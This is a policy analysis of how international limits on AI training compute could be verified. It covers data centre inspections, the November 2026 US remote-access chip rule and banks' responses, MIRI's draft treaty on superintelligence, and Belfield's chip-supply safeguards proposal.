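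One remedy is to keep AI chips apart from everything else. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would partly do this by letting owners keep their AI chips and use them for permitted work, but only in facilities that meet monitoring and security requirements. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend separation for a different reason. If governments don't put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, inspectors can visit the AI chips without seeing military secrets.

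A strict ban on housing AI chips and ordinary servers in the same building would make it especially hard to use the national cloud as a disguise. If the ministries' servers were in one building and the AI chips in another, the operator could no longer attribute the second building's electricity use to storing hospital files. The ban would also hurt honest operators, because many customers want AI and ordinary computing in the same place. Separate halls with their own electricity meters might give inspectors most of the benefit with less disruption to operators, as long as inspectors could check the wiring.

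### Checking a building against its plans

Nuclear inspectors already check wiring, pipes and walls. In a process called design information verification, a government submits a facility's plans and inspectors compare them with the building, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster of AI chips.

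For a data centre, the plans would show the computer halls, power lines, cooling loops and network cables. Inspectors could measure the rooms and trace each cable and pipe to its end. They could also use the capacity of the transformers and chillers to work out the maximum number of chips the building could run. Visits would be least intrusive, and hidden rooms easiest to find, before the chips and files arrive. Inspectors would still need to return later, because the owner could rebuild the inside.

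The security review in Port Moresby included an informal version of this check. It found faults in the layout, but only after the data centre had opened.

Design verification could establish that the national cloud has no secret rooms, and perhaps that it can run 10,000 H100s. But if the plans openly showed a 16-megawatt building, it would pass, and the inspectors would still have to ask why a government cloud needs so much power.

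### Ready now, or in five years

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six main ways to check large-scale AI work. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The other three are security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably get around these until researchers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, searches for hidden sites and design verification as supplements, because a capable state might evade them or because they cover only part of what needs checking.

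Harack and colleagues similarly judge that countries could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. In their proposal, each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it. The operator would later submit the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would check that the data matched the codes and that the work had followed the rules, without showing either side the other's secrets.

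The codes could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think countries might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the most thorough network devices would require companies to redesign the hardware next to the chips, and that precise monitoring could require one device per chip, or millions in total. Spending has been small so far. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of such devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range.

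They also disagree about evidence from people. Baker and colleagues think a full whistleblower or interview programme could check compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on one, because people may be unreliable and questioning them creates security risks. Harack and colleagues' view seems right for the national cloud, because a whistleblower's story would need confirmation from inside the building, which the host could refuse to provide.

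The technical methods have the same problem, since the host would have to let somebody install the devices. That leaves mostly methods that need no consent for monitoring a country outside the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider these methods of limited use for learning what a computer is calculating, but crucial for detecting undeclared sites.

### A 15-megawatt site and a 150-megawatt site

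The table compares a site slightly smaller than the hypothetical national cloud with one ten times as large. The calculations are for H100s that each draw 1.6 kilowatts, including cooling, and run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The range for the number of chips is based on Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and the cost is based on its estimate of $30 billion per 1,000 megawatts.

| | 15 MW | 150 MW |
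|---|---|---|
| H100s | 9,400 | 94,000 |
| Range an outside estimate might give | 6,700–13,000 | 67,000–130,000 |
| Cost | $450 million | $4.5 billion |
| Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 to 8 hours |
| Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months | 1 month |

Searchers would very probably find the larger site if nobody disguised it. It is about the average size of the data centres on Epoch AI's map, and satellites could observe its construction from the clearing of the land. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. Calling it a national cloud would do little to disguise it, because it would use at least 30 times as much power as Senegal's government data centre at Diamniadio probably does, and a loan for its whole cost would be 25 times the size of Kenya's.

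An outside estimate of the number of chips at the larger site would still be rough. The range in the table spans more than 60,000 chips, nearly seven times the number at the smaller site. The owner could therefore understate the count by 10,000 without contradicting the satellite images.

The 15-megawatt site is just above the size that the image classifier could recognise, and there are many others like it. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the number has probably risen since. If the host presents the site as its national cloud, its location is already known, but someone has to question its stated purpose. The most useful evidence would then be the chip order, the electricity contract and the people who work there.

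Using several methods improves the chance of detection. Suppose satellite images, supplier records and a whistleblower programme each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the site's real purpose before it opened. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because the same cover story could satisfy both the analyst looking at the images and the company selling the chips, leaving only an insider who knew it was false.

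Investigators also have little time once the chips are running. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for thousands of chips working for several months, whereas the smaller site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A large data centre takes about two years to build, which gives investigators much longer to question the size of its power supply and the number of chips on order.

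## The US rule of November 2026 and the response of lenders

Chip sellers and banks can question a data centre's purpose long before it opens, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives both a strong reason to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for AI chips going to five countries, and for chips going anywhere if Chinese companies will use enough of them remotely. Within days, banks slowed or paused billions of dollars in loans to Asian data centres.

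### Licences by country and by customer

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in each of them. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

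Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restores licence requirements for three older groups of countries, which include China, Russia and the Gulf states. Kenya, Senegal and Papua New Guinea, where China Eximbank financed government data centres, are in none of these groups. American chips could therefore still go to a national cloud in Kenya, Senegal or Papua New Guinea without a destination-based licence.

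The worldwide requirement applies when a seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out as follows:

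990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 760 H100s, which need about 1.2 megawatts with cooling. It is also equivalent to about 340 B200s, or fewer than five of the 32 racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta. Garcia Herrero considers it low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is true if Chinese companies rent the whole site, but a large data centre could still rent them a few hundred chips without a licence.

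The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" to keep companies from staying under the threshold by dividing their chips among several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities on a network that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Sites that train one model together would probably count as linked, but it is less clear whether sites that run separate jobs for the same customer would.

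The next table shows how the rule would apply to the earlier cases if the chips were being sold today and the seller knew who the main user was.

| Sale | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 Blackwell chips for INF Tech in Jakarta | Yes | Yes, at 82 million TPP |
| 2,400 H100s for the Chinese developer in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, at 38 million TPP |
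| 10,000 H100s for a national cloud in Kenya, with a Chinese developer | No | Yes, at up to 158 million TPP |
| The same national cloud, with a Japanese developer | No | No |
| A national cloud in Malaysia, with a Japanese developer | Yes | No |

### What the seller has to know

Sellers already had to follow up warning signs. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, the new rule adds a presumption that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. Sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must also check whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

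This makes it harder to use a shell company like the one in Kuala Lumpur. Its three Malaysian directors might satisfy a quick check, but a seller that looked into indirect ownership would find an offshore parent and would have to ask who was behind it. A refusal to answer would be a warning sign, though a convincing false answer might still deceive the seller.

The national cloud is a harder case because the host government does own the data centre and can prove it. A seller would have to ask who else will use the chips, and the answer would come from the host's project company, whose technical staff work for the developer.

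The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Sites that already supplied that much when the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social media site, could be awkward to enforce. The licence requirement for Chinese customers does not apply to these systems because, the Bureau argues, they do not pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance, which runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems, also develops AI models, and the same chips can usually do both. A licensing officer would have to know what the chips were computing, which is the hardest of the four possible secrets to check from outside.

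### Earlier US rules

For most of the past two decades, the US government did not apply its export regulations to computing capacity provided over a network. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion from January 2009, which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2014. The new rule narrows this exception, but companies in most countries can still rent American chips freely.

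The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was much broader. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the export of some advanced models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The national cloud's 10,000 H100s, nearly six times that limit, would not have qualified for the exception, whatever the developer's nationality.

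American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the earlier rule. The November 2026 rule formally withdraws it. The earlier rule would have been stricter than the new one for a non-Chinese developer and a host that is not on the new list.

The government then began to control remote access through conditions on individual licences. In January 2026 it started to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of refusing them. According to the Federal Register, a seller could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau relied on the buyer in China to keep out other users there, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the buyer's checks on remote users had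 to look especially for companies on US blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that guidance in May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies needed a licence to buy chips anywhere outside the United States, because this requirement predated the abandoned rule. Existing data centre operators did not have to switch anything off, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s, but could rent the same number from a Singaporean company without one. The November rule largely removes this difference between buying and renting.

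The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the text of the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Bureau now has to decide the licence applications.

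### Stalled loans

Lenders reacted quickly because the rule threatened their borrowers' income. A company that borrows to buy chips and rents them out may now be unable to get the chips, or may lose the customer whose rent would have repaid the loan.

Faisal summarises a Bloomberg report from late November on four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, that faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders. None had been reported cancelled. Three were for Bridge Data Centres, the cloud company Aolani and the data centre company Digital Halo. The fourth was probably a $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) lists it with the other three, and it brings the total to $7.75 billion.

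Reuters later described two more deals in doubt, in a story carried by AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

| Borrower | Amount | Reported Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some paused for further checks |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Stopped bringing in other lenders |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Asked whether it needs a licence |
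| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Five discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| Thai data centre | $300 million | None named | One fund withdrew |

The six add up to about $11.5 billion, but Bridge accounts for more than half. These are the amounts the companies hoped to borrow, not money that banks have lost.

Zankore is an Indonesian company that Nvidia, Nokia and Indosat (the telecoms company in the INF Tech deal) are developing. It signed its loan in September but has not drawn any of the money. Its lenders, including Citigroup and United Overseas Bank, want to know whether it can legally import the chips and rent them out remotely. They are also considering what would happen if the US government granted a licence and later withdrew it.

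The rule also affects projects outside the five countries. PaleBlueDot, a Californian company, is planning a site in South Korea, so the requirements for Malaysia and its neighbours do not apply. Its lenders are still worried because the site would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The project might qualify for the exemption if the chips are used only to recommend posts, but probably not if they are also used to train AI models.

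The banks did not stop lending altogether. AsiaOne reports that data centre borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December, 45 per cent more than in 2025. Singapore bankers expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, according to Faisal. CFi.CN reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

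Citigroup and JPMorgan made the most specific known change to a contract. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) describes a clause that would make Bridge responsible for complying with US chip rules and the US trade blacklist. A breach could let the banks declare a default, which normally lets them demand early repayment. Most loan contracts already cover sanctions, but in more general terms. The parties were still negotiating, so the wording could change.

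The clause may not be a direct response to the new rule. Bloomberg reported it on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, and banks rarely draft new loan terms in two or three days. Bridge had another problem, because it used to sell computing capacity in Malaysia to Megaspeed, the company under investigation over alleged smuggling. Bridge told lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company.

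About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that they had not changed their terms and thought American banks had more to lose. Southeast Asian, European and Chinese banks have provided at least 62 per cent of the region's syndicated data centre loans since 2023, so a borrower that disliked the clause could look for other lenders. But if Citigroup and JPMorgan stayed in the lending group, the clause could protect every bank in it.

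### How a lender can act as a check

When rent from a data centre will repay a loan, the bank usually asks to see the lease, the tenant's accounts and perhaps a guarantee from the tenant's parent company. The chip seller may never see these documents. Later, the bank may also see which company pays the rent and from which account.

The bank can also withhold money, because banks normally pay out large construction loans in stages and the borrower has to meet conditions before each payment. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may want to see a US licence before letting a borrower draw money for chips. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that banks increasingly ask for this.

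The chips arrive last and would take up 78 per cent of the national cloud's loan, so a commercial lender that asked for a licence before the chip order could still hold back that money after the host had finished the building.

Purush also expects data centre operators to ask each customer who will use the computing capacity, and to make customers report any change in ownership or use. This could matter more than the bank's own checks, because a bank looks at a data centre a few times a year, while the operator deals with the customer every day. The default clause gives the operator a reason to report problems with a customer, because the operator could lose the whole loan over the customer's deception.

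Lenders lose much of their influence once they have paid out the money. Two of Reuters' sources said banks might cancel a signed but unused loan if the borrower failed to get a licence. Cancelling a loan that has already paid for thousands of chips is much less attractive, because the borrower might go bankrupt and the bank would then have to sell used chips that may themselves need a licence. Purush points out that an operator that lost its main customer would still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest.

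Nvidia may also be unintentionally weakening lenders' checks on tenants. AsiaOne reports that the company has offered some customers' lenders financial guarantees, support for the resale value of chips and promises to rent computing capacity. A bank with such a guarantee has less to lose if the real tenant disappears, so it has less reason to find out who the tenant is.

### Deals that lenders would miss

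The national cloud would avoid this check because the lender is on the developer's side. A state bank in the developer's country would not need to ask for an American licence, and might have helped to design the cover story. If the rule applied, the chip seller would still need a licence, so its checks would matter more than the bank's.

A rich developer can also do without project loans. ByteDance, with its $29.5 billion loan, can lend to the companies that host its chips or pay them in advance, and Alibaba may have done this for Megaspeed. In that case, no outside lender has to check that the rent is secure.

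False declarations can mislead even an independent bank. In the case of the Malaysian hard drives, a bank lending to the operator would have seen a Malaysian tenant and a valid lease. It might have discovered the Chinese developer by tracing the rent payments, but banks trace payments to catch money laundering and fraud, and regular payments from a real company would not look very suspicious.

Faisal reports that the law firm Katten told clients to worry more about a data centre's mix of customers than its location. This is good advice for finding Chinese tenants, but it would not help a lender notice a Japanese developer training models in secret, because American export law gives the lender no reason to care about such a developer.

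### Controls on money and technical help

The US can punish a lender directly under its export law. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to finance, sell, store or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. In October 2024 the Bureau published guidance for banks on complying with it. A bank that learned of a forbidden Chinese user and kept paying for chips could therefore be breaking the law itself. American banks are the easiest to punish, which helps to explain why Citigroup and JPMorgan acted first.

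Separate rules bar "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) from supporting certain foreign activities without a licence, even when no American goods are involved. Support includes financing and servicing. The restricted activities include nuclear weapons, missiles, some military intelligence work and advanced chip-making in China, but not ordinary AI training. An American engineer who helped to run a secret training site would risk breaking these rules if the engineer knew that a Chinese intelligence agency would use the model, but probably not if the model was for a commercial developer elsewhere.

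The Treasury's rules on outbound investment come closer to controlling AI itself. Since January 2025, they have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rules mainly cover shares, joint ventures and loans that give the lender rights like an owner's, so they usually wouldn't cover an ordinary loan to a Malaysian data centre company.

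Ownership checks may soon extend to lenders. The Bureau's Affiliates Rule, which the US government suspended in November 2025, extends a blacklisted company's restrictions to any firm it owns at least half of. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) warned in August that the rule's return would require companies to check who owns their customers, suppliers and financing parties. A chip seller might then have to check who owns the bank financing a purchase, as well as who owns the buyer.

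US controls mostly don't cover general technical help. They apply to specific technology, such as certain chip designs and software, but an engineer's experience of cooling a data centre or repairing a network is much harder to license. Chinese controls may come to cover more of this help. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

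If the draft covers the know-how for building a large cluster, a Chinese company might need permission from China's commerce ministry to send engineers to a host country. The ministry would then have a record of the project and could refuse permission. This would be an obstacle for a private company acting alone, but it would not stop a project that the Chinese government supported. Foreign inspectors would have no right to see the ministry's records.

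### Proposals to locate chips

Congress has considered adding technical checks to the legal ones. Wen reports that lawmakers wanted to put several export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The best-known proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025. Within 180 days of the law's passage, exported AI chips would have to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would also have to tell the Bureau if they learned that a chip had gone elsewhere.

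One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

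Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A faster answer would therefore show that a chip was not in Shanghai, but the test could not distinguish Johor from Jakarta, since both are less than 1,000 kilometres from Singapore. Slow networks also delay answers from chips that have not been moved, which makes the result less precise. A disconnected chip gives no answer, but if 10,000 chips failed to answer, that would be a good reason to visit the site.

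Nvidia opposes compulsory controls inside chips. It argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit hidden access or a remote off switch. Such controls could also reduce its sales, as Chinese regulators had questioned the company a few days earlier about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. However, a location check does not require an off switch, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers see where their chips are.

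Location data could help settle the allegation that Megaspeed's chips went to China. It would have added little in Jakarta, where INF Tech's chips stayed in the declared building while their user was in Shanghai. Chips in the national cloud would also pass every location check.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House of Representatives but not yet law, deals with the user instead. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology directly. The November rule does this indirectly, by requiring a licence when someone exports a chip, passes it on or changes its use. That requirement may be hard to apply to a chip that has been in Malaysia for two years and never moves. The bill would give the Bureau a firmer legal basis for such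 cases, but the Bureau would still need to find out who was logging in.

### Objections from hosts and industry

Malaysia has a lot to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025 its trade ministry stressed that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. After the new US rule came out, the government said data centres had to comply, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026).

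The rule may explain the change of tone. The Bureau warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips or blacklistings. Such threats can secure cooperation, but they also support the complaint that the United States is deciding who may use buildings in other countries. The United States replies that no country has a right to American chips and that hosts are free to use chips from elsewhere, but most hosts have little choice because Chinese chips are still scarce.

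The exemption for American companies is harder to defend as fair. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import chips that Microsoft can install nearby without one. The US government can argue, correctly, that it has far more legal power over Microsoft and will receive reports on the chips, but the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local competitors.

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A host that obeys Washington might therefore face pressure from Beijing, a large investor in the region.

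The industry's legal complaint is about past deals. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about earlier deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators who had read the opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think that renting out chips was legal, and some of them signed five- to seven-year contracts. The 90-day period gives them time to apply for a licence, but they may not get one.

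Companies may also object that the threshold of 760 H100s is too low. The largest American data centres have far more computing capacity, and a higher threshold would spare many ordinary customers the paperwork. But even 760 H100s could train a model at the MIRI draft's limit within weeks, so a much higher threshold would be of little use to anyone worried about models of that size. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Existing operators need their licences about four weeks later, so many will have to apply before they know whether the threshold will change.

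## The draft agreement on superintelligence and its rules for outside countries

The US rule of November 2026 depends on who uses the chips, so a Japanese developer could train models in a Kenyan national cloud without breaking it. MIRI's draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cover developers of any nationality in its member countries. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and calls many of its numbers guesses. But its fifteen articles are written in treaty language, and several deal directly with countries that do not join.

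The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which at first would have no other members. A technical body under the Council would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the limits.

### Limits on training and chips

Article IV does not regulate training runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report its code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of these are already free to download. The hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes, 10²³ in 7 hours and 10²⁴ in 2.9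 days.

Putting the chips abroad would not make such a run legal. Each member promises not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the limits. This phrase applies to the developer, so a developer with its headquarters in a member country would break the rule even if every chip were in Kenya. It could try to avoid this by setting up a subsidiary in the host country and moving its researchers there. The members would then have to argue about whose jurisdiction the subsidiary was in.

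Article V gives members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site and list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Members must update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, which makes it harder to write chips off and send them abroad. None of these duties applies to a host country that has not joined.

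Article VI normally bars members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Members also need the technical body's approval to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. That includes the processors in practically all modern servers, so a host country outside the agreement might be able to replace the servers that hold its hospital files only if the body approves the sale.

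Article VI restricts only chips and chip-making machines, although the draft's definition of AI hardware includes cooling, power supplies and network equipment. A developer could therefore legally send the host almost everything else it needed for the national cloud. If the chips had arrived before the agreement took effect, Article VI would do little to stop the project.

### Does the ban on assistance cover a loan?

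Under Article VIII, members "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research", and the examples include "funding", "hosting" and "providing controlled tools or chips". This probably does not cover a loan for a data centre, because every item on the list refers to research. The technical body would choose what to ban from several categories, such as better training methods, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. The categories do not include building a data centre or training a large model with known methods. Article IV deals with such training separately.

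A loan for a laboratory that was developing banned training methods would clearly break the rule. A loan or construction contract for a building, a power supply and some servers would probably not, even if the lender or builder knew that a developer would use the site for an illegal training run. MIRI's commentary on the article describes an example close to the national cloud, in which a company in one country hires a person in a second country to operate chips in a third, but that example is also about research.

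The draft also leaves unclear whom the ban binds. MIRI's post on countries outside the agreement describes the ban as covering members "and their persons", but the paragraph in the agreement mentions only the members, meaning governments. The ban might cover a state lender such as China Eximbank as part of its government, but it might not bind a private bank or builder unless that company's government passed a law against assisting.

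Article I is broader and forbids members to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). But the sentence ends "as described in this Agreement", which refers back to the narrower articles.

A clause on finance would have to name lenders and builders, and apply to the data centre instead of the research. It might read:

> No Party shall finance, insure, build, equip, staff or operate a data centre drawing more than 1 megawatt in a non-Party state, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, unless the host state has declared the site to the technical body and accepted inspections for as long as it operates.

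The clause sets its limit in terms of electrical power because a lender sees the plans for the power supply long before anyone orders chips. A limit equivalent to 16 H100s would be about 26 kilowatts, which would bring many ordinary server rooms under the clause. One megawatt can power and cool about 625 H100s, which would take nearly seven weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a one-megawatt limit would probably apply to Senegal's government data centre at Diamniadio, so some honest hosts would have to accept inspectors to borrow.

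Two additions would make the clause harder to avoid. Lenders should have to ask who will use the computing capacity, since otherwise they could truthfully say they didn't know. They should also have to stop paying out existing loans if the host refuses to declare the site. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a partial precedent, since it requires every country to outlaw the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for non-state groups. Most data centres are harmless, so allowing loans with inspections makes more sense than banning the loans.

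Such a clause would help mainly because a loan is easier to prove than a training run. If a member's state bank had paid for an undeclared 16-megawatt site, the other members could show a breach from the loan contract and the building, without finding out what the chips were computing.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

Under Article X, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council agrees, the country where the site is located must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Inspectors who received a tip on the first day of a three-day training run might therefore arrive before it ended. Until they arrive, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each member has to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

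The Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own. If either government were secretly backing the developer, the inspection would probably never happen.

The draft requires "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors, and doesn't limit this duty to members. But the national cloud's host has not joined, so the Council could only ask it for information or permission. The developer's offices in its home country would be a better target. Inspectors there could look for records of remote connections, a copy of the finished model, and the people who trained it.

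Article X would also help a technician who reported the host's data centre, because members must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents. The technician would have to leave the host country to receive asylum. The article also cancels any secrecy agreement that would prevent such a report. This could include the confidentiality clauses in Chinese state loans, though the host's courts might still punish an official who disclosed the terms.

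### Measures against outsiders

Article XII is the only part of the draft that could let members act against the site itself without the host's consent. It applies when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside a member country, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the computers, seize the chips or destroy the site.

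A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is very far from superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But under Article II, members must assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. They could therefore treat a three-day run at the national cloud as grounds for sanctions and, in the worst case, an attack. The host could object that it had never accepted the limits.

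According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, members must help with reasonable measures against outside countries, or at least not obstruct them, but they need not enforce the ban themselves.

The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a country may strike first even when an attack is clearly imminent, and a training run is much further from an attack than an imminent threat is. An agreement among members also cannot remove a non-member's protection under the Charter.

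The national cloud's ordinary work would also give it some protection, because members must try to avoid harming civilians and essential services. The building would hold hospital files and tax records, and cutting off its electricity could shut down the hospitals' computers as well as the training run.

### What a host would gain by joining

MIRI would prefer to persuade outside countries to join. It suggests giving new members technical help and access to supervised computing clusters for socially useful work, with richer members paying a share of the costs. Countries that stayed out could face bans on exporting their AI services to members, as well as the restrictions on chips.

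Some of this would be cheap. At the rental prices used earlier, the capacity of 500 H100s costs about $1 million a month, so providing that much to each of twenty host countries would cost about $240 million a year, less than the loan in the hypothetical case.

The developer's loan was attractive partly because the host would get its own data centre, which rented capacity would not provide. Technical help might matter more than rented capacity. If members trained local staff or paid an independent operator, the host could have a national cloud without depending on the developer's engineers, and the developer would lose control of the operating records.

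The draft makes few of these promises binding. The Executive Council's members would pay its regular budget, so small countries would not have to, and sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. But no article requires richer members to provide computing time or technical help. A cautious host country would want both guaranteed in writing before it turned down an infrastructure loan.

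### Making chip supply depend on safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a gentler arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the best AI chips to a country that failed the check. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards.

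Belfield would introduce the chip controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.
2. Everyone who holds a chip signs for it, and the last recorded holder is responsible if it disappears. Inspectors check suppliers at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, for instance to confirm their location or limit how many can work together.
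4. Members stop supplying countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

The third phase depends on hardware technology, some of which is more mature than the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers 20 hardware mechanisms and rates their feasibility on a four-point scale, with the top grade for mechanisms that companies could deploy now.

Audits of data centres would develop separately. Companies would first report large data centres and training runs to their own government. Later, auditors would receive anonymous usage reports and send test messages to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared training run. Visits would follow, and eventually the international agency would try inspections abroad, limited to the largest clusters and perhaps to a few random racks. Belfield expects this to take a long time. The IAEA's standard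 inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
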